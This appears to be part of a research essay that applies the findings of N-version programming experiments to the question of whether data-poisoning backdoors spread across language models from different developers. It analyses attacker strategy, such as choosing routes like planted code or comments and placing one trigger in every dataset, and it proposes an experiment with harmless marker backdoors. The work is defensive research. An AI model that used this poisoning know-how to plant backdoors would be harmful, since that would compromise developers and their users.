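### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Researchers could test the assumption at more ordinary failure rates. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks them against fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work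 with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, but this happened on 1,255. Knight and Leveson put the gap at 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level. Based on their failure table, three or more independent programs should have failed together on fewer than one of the million tests, but they did so on 704. Eight programs failed together on two of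 those tests.

Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, because all the common faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but every time the second failed, the first failed too.

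Identical mistakes did not always make programs fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but the fault made two of them fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson later reported that programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Comparing the faults in two programs is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will fail together, and comparing the documents in two training sets is similarly poor for predicting whether the models will share a backdoor.

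About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They limited their finding to the one application they studied and did not reject N-version programming altogether. But they warned that leaving diversity to chance may not be effective. They noted that hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures.

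### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment over the next few years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had not really practised N-version programming, because they worked alone, with no required method and too few acceptance tests, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

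Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, so its result didn't contradict Knight and Leveson's. The UCLA team's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment in which Kelly took part had also found that failures were not independent. That experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used twenty versions written by sixty programmers at four universities.

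The reply is convincing on independence. The critics had a better case that a more careful process can reduce the number of shared faults. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) compared the experiments of the period. He reports that in the NASA experiment, the average group of three versions failed only four times less often than a single version, largely because many programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. In a later flight-control experiment with tighter rules and more testing, the improvement was about thirteenfold.

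Bishop also gives a reason why the anti-missile problem may have been close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or". If one condition is true, the combined answer is true whatever the others are, so a program that gets another condition wrong still gives the right answer. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Programs with quite different errors can therefore fail on the same inputs.

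Even teams that programmed well were affected by what they had in common. In one project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. When Bishop and his colleagues tested the three programs against each other, every fault they found came from a gap or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the same text differently, and two appeared in two versions.

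### Whether correlated versions are still worth having

Voting among programs can greatly reduce failures even when the programs don't fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%. The groups therefore failed nearly forty times as often as they would have with independent failures, but only about one-seventeenth as often as a single program.

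Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, used the Knight and Leveson data to argue that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one very good one and cost less in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, likewise read the known experiments as showing that diverse software is more reliable on average.

An average can hide a lot. Bishop considers the pessimistic case in which all faulty versions have the same fault, so that a group of three is safe only if at least two versions have no fault at all. If p is the chance that a version has no fault, the chance that the group is safe is

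p² × (3 − 2p).

At p = 0.5, three versions are exactly as risky as one. At 0.9 they carry less than a third of the risk of a single version, and at 0.99 less than a thirtieth. Below 0.5, voting increases the risk. This kind of diversity helps most when the versions are already good, so Bishop treats it as an addition to quality control, not a replacement.

Industry never agreed on whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Boeing's reason was that keeping the teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. AI developers who kept their data secret from each other would face a similar problem,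 because they could no longer compare what they had found in it.

### The same experiment with language models

Language models can now write many versions of a program for little money. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five coding-agent systems and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

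Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 tests, but this happened on 429. Most of the failures came from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

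They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents.

About two-thirds of the groups (68%) never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 tests each, and none failed on more than 419. A single shared fault would produce this pattern. If two of the three programs in a group had the fault, voting would not correct it, and the group would fail on the same tests as either of them alone. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures by single programs.

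A buyer could also have done better without a vote by choosing the right program. OpenAI's Codex wrote 11 of the programs that passed, and none of them ever failed. But nobody could have known this before the million tests, and the hard part of relying on one version is knowing in advance which is best.

A second experiment covered many more problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed some basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

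They also measured how much of the benefit of independence a vote achieved:

share achieved = actual gain from voting ÷ gain if failures were independent.

| What the three versions had in common | Share achieved | Reliability of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.90 |
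| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Different styles | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Changing the model made the most difference and changing the prompt made the least. But even with different models, voting gained less than half of what it would have if the versions had failed independently. Using five versions instead of three hardly changed this share.

In the last column, groups from a single model were slightly more reliable than mixed groups, even though they gained less from voting. This is probably because the strongest models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The quality of the versions mattered more than their diversity, as it did when three developers could all have used the strictest filter.

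### Why separate work fails together

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically why even versions written in complete isolation would tend to fail together. They started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others.

Let d(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two teams work separately, so for any one input their failures really are independent, and the chance that both fail on it is d(x) × d(x). Users supply many different inputs, so the overall chance is the average of d(x)² over all of them. For any quantity, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the quantity varies. Therefore

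chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the teams never communicated.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, each version fails on each of these with probability 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. The average difficulty is 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

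Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways, so that what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. If a(x) is the difficulty of an input for the first method and b(x) its difficulty for the second, then

chance that both fail = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini therefore name negative dependence as a better goal than independence.

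Negative dependence has occurred in real programs. Bishop describes pairs of faults in the reactor project where, in similar functions, one program erred only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. The two faults never caused a failure on the same input, because the right answer would have had to be both 0 and 1. But nobody had planned this, and other pairs of faults in the same project caused failures on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

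*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same formula to cases where one AI model writes software and another checks it. Here a(x) is the chance that the first model makes a mistake, and b(x) is the chance that the second misses it. If a single underlying difficulty makes both more likely, the covariance can't be negative, so multiplying the two average rates would underestimate how many mistakes get through, or at best get it right.

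### A poisoning campaign as the input

The formulas apply to training data if the "input" is a whole poisoning campaign and a "failure" is a model acquiring that campaign's backdoor. The difficulty d(x) is then the chance that campaign x gets enough pages into a developer's training set to plant its backdoor.

For developers who build their pipelines in similar ways, the Eckhardt and Lee result is discouraging, because the poison threshold makes campaigns nearly all-or-nothing. In the earlier example, a campaign of fewer than 160,000 attempts almost always failed and one of more than 210,000 almost always succeeded, whichever developer it reached. So d(x) is close to 0 for small campaigns and close to 1 for large ones, and the variance is about as large as it can be. If half of all campaigns are large enough, each developer is compromised half the time. Independence would predict that two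 developers are both compromised a quarter of the time, but the formula gives

0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5.

The second developer's separately built pipeline adds almost no protection. This is the result for developers who leave diversity to chance.

The Littlewood and Miller result applies to developers who choose different data on purpose. Suppose there are three types of campaign, using blog comments, uploaded PDFs and public code. Developer A drops all PDFs and developer B drops all comments, but both keep code because they need it. A campaign succeeds with probability 0.8 against a developer who accepts its type of text, independently for each developer, and never succeeds against one who doesn't.

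| Type of campaign | Succeeds against A | Succeeds against B | Succeeds against both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Comments | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. PDFs | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3. Code | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

If the three types are equally common, each developer is compromised with probability 0.53. If their failures were independent, the chance that both are compromised would be 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.28. The actual chance is 0.21, which is lower than under independence and gives a covariance of −0.07.

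An attacker who wants to backdoor both models won't choose a type at random, though. Planting code succeeds against both with probability 0.64, which is three times the average and more than twice what independence predicts. The negative covariance is correct as an average over types, but that average includes campaigns this attacker would never run.

If an attacker can choose which campaign to run, defenders need to reduce the largest value in the last column rather than the average. Changing how comments and PDFs are divided between the developers doesn't affect that value. If developer A could also keep out planted code, the largest value for a single campaign would fall to zero.

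The attacker would then have to run two campaigns, one in comments for A and one in PDFs for B, with the same trigger in both. If each still succeeded with probability 0.8, both models would have the backdoor with probability 0.64, as before. The developers would still benefit, because two campaigns take more resources than one and the attacker could be noticed in either.

### Accidents and attacks

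In the programming experiments, nobody was trying to make the 27 programs fail together, and the test inputs were random. Their failures still coincided about ten times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. An adversary would cause far more shared failures than random inputs did.

The 1986 data give an idea of how much more likely an attacker's chosen input is to break the vote than a random one. On random inputs, the average group of three programs failed about 0.004% of the time. Now suppose an attacker has found one of the two inputs on which eight of the 27 programs failed. A group of three chosen at random has about a 20% chance of including at least two of those eight, so the attacker is about 5,000 times as likely to break the vote as a random input is, with the same programs. An attacker who knew which three programs were in use could look for an input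 that broke that particular group.

Accidental faults also often disappear when conditions change slightly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures, because many faults appeared only in a particular state that the two machines did not reach at the same moment. Small differences of this kind are less likely to disable a backdoor. The command-line agents issued the malicious command just as readily for file paths that had appeared in no poisoned document. Small differences between developers' data may therefore prevent many accidental shared errors but do very little against a backdoor.

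Developers have one advantage over the programmers, who couldn't avoid the hard inputs because all the versions of a program have to give the same answer to every input. Training sets have no such requirement, so a developer can leave out comments if the model is good enough without them. But developers can't leave out everything an attacker might poison, and the sources they all consider essential have the same role as the shared specification in the reactor project.

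Attackers search for security flaws in widely used software, which makes those flaws a closer comparison to planted backdoors than mistakes in student programs. An attacker who knows of a shared flaw, such as Heartbleed, can use it against every system that has it, and otherwise can use a different flaw for each system.

Knight and Leveson drew the lesson from hardware design that designers have to look for what their systems have in common and remove it, and this applies to attacks as well. For training data, that means finding out which kinds of planted text get into which developers' training sets. No public record of this seems to exist, so developers who wanted to choose how their data differs would first have to compile one.

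## Testing whether models from different developers fail together

Researchers have measured how often models from different developers make the same ordinary mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured how often one poisoning campaign compromises several of these models. The results on ordinary mistakes are the nearest available evidence, though they are weaker evidence about backdoors than they appear. A direct test would be fairly easy to design.

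### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

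Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the team knew of no public connection between them. When the team had models grade each other's answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A company that uses one developer's model to review another's could have the same problem.

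For code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. On their scale, where 0 is the overlap expected from independent programs, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while a pair of weaker models scored 2.40. Errors in the answer key might explain part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' result. If the key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, the most accurate models will all be marked down for the same correct answer.

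Models also seem to make similar errors when they forecast real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The training data might have included some of the outcomes, so he removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

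Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, and contrasts them with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But his measure produces high correlations even for forecasters with nothing in common, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Suppose two people each pick a random number between 0.3 and 0.7 for every question, and half of the events happen. The correlation between their errors is

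variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of guesses) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.013) = 0.95.

The human figures therefore probably come from a different calculation. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, since the random guessers would then show no correlation.

### What counts as independence

The 60% on HELM has a similar weakness. Its baseline of one-third assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose each wrong answer. If models that err instead choose one wrong answer 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time, two independent models will give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²).

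Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection general. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty:

expected chance of a right answer = f(question's sensitivity to ability × model's ability + question's easiness).

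Here f converts any number into a probability. The team then looked for agreement beyond what these estimates predicted. After they accounted for difficulty, the correlations became much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The result also depended on which models Jo and colleagues included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations fell to the level of noise, and they reappeared as models from other developers were added. If every model in a group misses the same questions, the method counts those questions as hard and shows no correlation beyond that difficulty. A low correlation can therefore mean that the models are independent or that they are all alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true of HELM, whose models come mostly from the closed developers that matter most here. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they found clusters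 that matched the models' origins, which they take as evidence of some real shared failure.

They also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide in advance which shared causes count. Two models might both miss a bug because they had similar training data or because the bug was hard to spot. The difference matters to someone trying to find out whether the models had similar training data, but not to a company that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

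Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, so that picking the same tempting wrong answer no longer counted as evidence of a link. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how well a program compressed their answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Models that differ more seem to share fewer mistakes, but some of the excess agreement may still come from hard questions, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate.

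The format of the questions can change how often models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models on the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly when the options were given, but without them there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

### Training several models on one dataset

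*Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that, without more data, it is sometimes impossible to make several models trained on one dataset fail independently.

Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual records, and a dataset covers 1,000 applicants. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, every model trained on it may wrongly reject people from the group, no matter how many models there are. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants, and to 0.01% about 9,200. In the worst case, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail on the same person.

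Training models on separate datasets prevents shared failures more effectively than retraining on the same data. If a model trained on one sample gets a case wrong with probability q, then t models trained on t independent samples all get it wrong with probability q^t. At q = 0.1, three models fail together one time in a thousand. Retraining on the same data can also help when a mistake depends mainly on the random seed, but it helps much less when the mistake comes from the data.

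A backdoor comes from the data, so changing the random seed does not reliably prevent it. Splitting the data may not help either. The proof for separate datasets assumes independent samples, but a poisoner can put the same trigger in every dataset. If a crawl contains 1,000 poisoned documents and two developers each train on a random half, each gets about 500, twice the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

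### Why shared mistakes say little about backdoors

Two models can miss the same hard question even if they have no training text in common. Ordinary benchmarks don't contain a planted trigger, so a shared backdoor adds nothing to the measured correlation between the models' errors. Two models could therefore make very different mistakes on a benchmark and still both respond to a trigger such as "velmarind".

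Shared mistakes are more informative when they are unusual. The near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models are hard to explain by difficulty alone and suggest a common origin. If the models do have a common origin, they could easily share a backdoor too. Very high agreement is therefore a warning sign, but low agreement is only weak evidence that models don't share a backdoor.

Earlier research also studied adversarial inputs, which are often changed too slightly for people to notice. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts the early finding that the same altered image can usually fool many networks, even those with different architectures and no training images in common. This finding doesn't show that training on different data is useless against attackers, though it can be misread that way.

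Adversarial inputs exploit patterns that models learn from ordinary data, and separate collections of photographs contain many of the same patterns. A backdoor's made-up trigger isn't one of those patterns, so a model that never trained on the poisoned data can't learn the backdoor. Training two models on different data can therefore keep them from sharing a backdoor and still leave both open to the same adversarial input.

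Transfer isn't inevitable for adversarial inputs either. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), researchers trained two kinds of simple model to tell handwritten digits apart, and more than 60% of the adversarial images made for one also fooled the other. When they trained the same kinds of model on specially altered images, each was still easy to fool, but the two needed different changes. An attacker could still fool both by making both changes to one image, much as an attacker with two backdoor triggers can put both in one file.

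### An experiment with harmless markers

A direct test would plant many small, harmless backdoors in raw web data and find out which of them reach which models. No published study seems to have done this from start to finish. A research team would:

1. Invent 20 markers, each a meaningless string linked to a harmless behaviour, such as the language switches planted in Gaperon. The team would also decide in advance what counts as activation.
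2. Put documents with each marker into a private copy of a raw crawl before any extraction or filtering, using several routes, such as comments, PDFs and code. Keeping the copy private ensures that nobody else trains on the markers.
3. Run the whole collection through each pipeline and count how many documents with each marker survive.
4. Train a small model on each pipeline's output, with the same architecture and the same amount of text.
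5. Try every trigger on every model.
6. Compare the share of markers that work in both models with the product of their separate shares.

If the models are independent, the two figures should be about equal. A higher joint rate means the backdoors tend to coincide, and a lower one means the two pipelines tend to let in different markers.

The markers must go in before curation because the pipelines differ at that stage. The main poisoning experiments did not include curation. Graf and colleagues followed planted comments through one pipeline. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of real anti-AI tools through four pipelines, which is close to the first half of this test.

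Counting documents after step 3 would be useful on its own, and much cheaper than training models. Closed developers could do it with their private pipelines and give a third party only the counts. They would not have to reveal their filters or data, but they would have to trust the third party with some information about what gets through.

The experiment would also need several controls:

- Ordinary documents from the same routes, to show whether a pipeline treats markers differently from other text. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of the code from a poisoning service passed a public pipeline, which sounds alarming until one learns that 95.0% of real code passed too.
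- Two models trained on the output of the same pipeline with different random seeds, to show how much sharing to expect when the data are identical.
- Models trained without markers, and decoy strings that appear in no document. A model that has learned to switch to French after any odd string would respond to the decoys as well.
- Markers added after curation, to separate those that a filter removed from those that the model failed to learn.

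### How many markers the test needs

If 20 markers are tested on two models, each with a 50% success rate, and the results are independent, the expected number of joint activations is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.9. Nine or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so fewer than nine would not show correlation.

That cutoff assumes that the team knew the 50% rates beforehand. If the team estimated the rates from the same 20 markers, it should instead use the number of markers that worked in each model. Suppose the same eight markers work in both models and no others work in either. Eight is below the cutoff, but if the models failed independently, we would expect them to share only 8 × 8 ÷ 20 = 3.2 markers on average, and the chance of all eight matching would be 1 in 125,970.

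Twenty markers are also too few to show that two models are independent. If five of the 20 work in both models, the true joint rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, and at 50% any marker that worked in one model would also work in the other. The table shows how often a larger test would detect a moderate correlation, with a true joint rate of 35% instead of the 25% expected if the models were independent.

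| Markers | Expected in both if independent | Needed to show correlation | Chance of detecting a moderate correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 24% |
| 100 | 25 | 33 | 70% |
| 200 | 50 | 61 | 92% |

These figures depend on each marker being an independent trial. If one extractor drops all comments, it removes all ten markers planted in comments at once, so those ten should count as little more than one. Adding routes may therefore be more useful than adding markers to the same route.

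The team could also get a misleading result by adjusting the number of documents until half of the markers work. That would put every marker close to the poison threshold, where independent filters look most effective, as in the earlier example of two pipelines. It would be better to plant each type of marker in several different numbers of documents and report the smallest number that works in both models. That figure would also help defenders more than an average correlation, because an attacker can choose the route and the size of the campaign.

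With three or more models, the team has to count how often the same marker activates all of them, because the overlap between pairs doesn't determine this. Suppose a quarter of the markers work only in model A, a quarter only in B, a quarter only in C, and a quarter in all three. Each model then responds to half of the markers and each pair shares a quarter, as if the models were independent. But if they were independent, only one-eighth of the markers would work in all three. Real models show a similar gap on ordinary questions. Chen found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, when the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%.

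### What small models would leave open

The survival counts from step 3 don't depend on model size, so they should apply to large models trained with the same pipelines. The activation results may not apply to frontier models, because size had little effect on the gibberish backdoor but a large effect on the command-line one.

Tests on small pretrained models would also miss the effects of post-training, which could weaken some markers and leave others intact. The team could give its models the same post-training and retest them, but developers' methods differ and are mostly secret. Harmless markers may also be easier to learn than a behaviour an attacker would want, and the researchers who plant them don't adapt to the filters.

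So if markers tend to coincide, that would be strong evidence against the particular pipelines tested. The opposite result would support the proposal less strongly, because an attacker might find a route that the team had not tried.

### Testing models that are already released

Outsiders can't plant markers in a finished model, but when someone finds a trigger in one model, they can test it on the others. They should run each model many times with and without the trigger, in the setting where it originally worked, because a trigger that makes an agent run a command may do nothing in a chat window. They should also test similar strings, in case the model reacts to any unusual string.

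If the trigger works in a second developer's model, the two models almost certainly have something in common. Both may have been trained on the same crawl, or one developer may have built on the other's model or trained on its outputs. A model released after the trigger became public may also have learned about it from news reports or research papers.

A negative result is useful to anyone worried about that trigger, provided the test recreated the right conditions, but it is weak evidence about other triggers. Even if ten triggers known to work in one model all failed in another, the second model could still share up to about a quarter of the first model's triggers, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes the ten are typical, but the triggers people find are probably the easiest to find.

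Testing random strings is very unlikely to reveal an unknown trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, so a billion tests would cover less than 0.001% of them.

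## What a developer gives up, and cheaper versions of the proposal

A developer that leaves out text its competitors use may end up with a weaker model. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in models whose developers left text out to differ from others. Several teams have left text out for other reasons, mostly copyright, and compared the resulting models. Their results are the best available guide to how large the loss would be.

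Early experiments gave developers good reason to expect weaker performance from models trained on fewer data sources. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of data. Varied sources such as books and web pages helped on most tasks, and the best models used every source available.

### Leaving out websites that block AI crawlers

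In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used the FineWeb-Edu dataset as it was. For the other, they removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%.

The restricted model did about as well as the unrestricted one on ten general benchmarks, averaging 42.8% against 42.5%. Its lead came from one benchmark, Winogrande, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. On the other nine, the restricted model averaged 41.1% and the unrestricted one 41.4%. When the training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average across all ten was 42.6%.

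The losses were in more specialised knowledge. The restricted model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions reworded to mislead it. It also did worse on medicine. Fan and colleagues took a restricted model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

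Developers probably give up so little by leaving out news because other sites republish it. Removing the opted-out sites lowered the share of documents containing a long passage that matched New York Times pages only from 0.354% to 0.267%. This is a problem for the proposal because planted text can spread the same way. Exclusions may be easiest on the developer when they leave most of the unwanted text in the data.

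*Apertus* (2025) reports similar exclusions at a much larger scale, for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older crawls as well, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. All the English web datasets still came from Common Crawl, so the exclusions did little to make Apertus's training data different from that of other models.

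They also tested stricter rules for post-training data, dropping examples whose licences did not allow commercial reuse. The average over thirteen scores for the 8-billion-parameter model fell by about 6%. Two versions of MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, account for the whole drop. The other eleven scores averaged 0.455 before the filtering and 0.456 after. One MMLU score fell from 0.513 to 0.253 under strict marking but only from 0.538 to 0.391 under looser marking, so part of the loss may have come from how the model formatted its answers.

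### Using only openly licensed text

A more drastic restriction is to use only text whose owners allow anyone to reuse it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected such text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and code. In their most controlled test, they trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each from different datasets. The model trained on the openly licensed mixture averaged 40.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for the model trained on FineWeb.

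The gap again depended on the subject. The two models scored about the same on school science and academic knowledge. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, the model trained on openly licensed text scored 39.9% and the one trained on FineWeb scored 48.2%. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that their data lacks the personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials that help on this test. Many blogs accept comments, so a developer who wants to avoid planted comments might have to give up this text too.

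They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens. The table compares it with Meta's first Llama model, which was the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, and with Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion.

| Benchmark | Comma, open licences | Llama 1 | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
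| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of eleven | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |

Comma matched a model from 2023, but a developer competing today needs far more text than the openly licensed collection holds. The collection has about 460 billion tokens after filtering. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, and reaching 10 trillion would take about 22 passes through the collection.

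Developers who only switch to a different pipeline can still use most of the web, but their models may perform worse. Li and colleagues, who built CuraWeb, trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on five selections from Common Crawl. Average scores after 200 billion tokens ranged from 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu to 48.1% for CuraWeb. The team's own dataset unsurprisingly came first, but the other four also differed by two points on average and by more than twelve on MMLU. If several developers had to use different pipelines, some would end up with one that suited their model less well.

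### Reading the remaining text more than once

A developer with less text can train on it repeatedly. *q0* (2026) cites earlier work which found that repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. A developer who gave up half of 10 trillion tokens could therefore train on the rest twice and lose little from the smaller volume. A developer who gave up nine-tenths would need ten passes to reach the same total, and the later passes would be worth less.

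Too many passes over the same text make a model worse. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), models predicted unseen text best after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then got worse. Larger models reached that point sooner, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) likewise recommends fewer passes for larger models when the amount of text is fixed. This is discouraging for frontier developers, who train the largest models.

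Better training methods can get more from the same data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, combined stronger safeguards against memorising the training text with ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged). They estimate that matching the best results achievable this way with 200 million tokens would otherwise take 5.17 times as much data. They project that the advantage continues with more data, but 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as they used.

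These methods use more computing power, and sometimes more time than a developer has. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, reports that getting the best result can take so many consecutive training steps that it is impractical even with plenty of processors.

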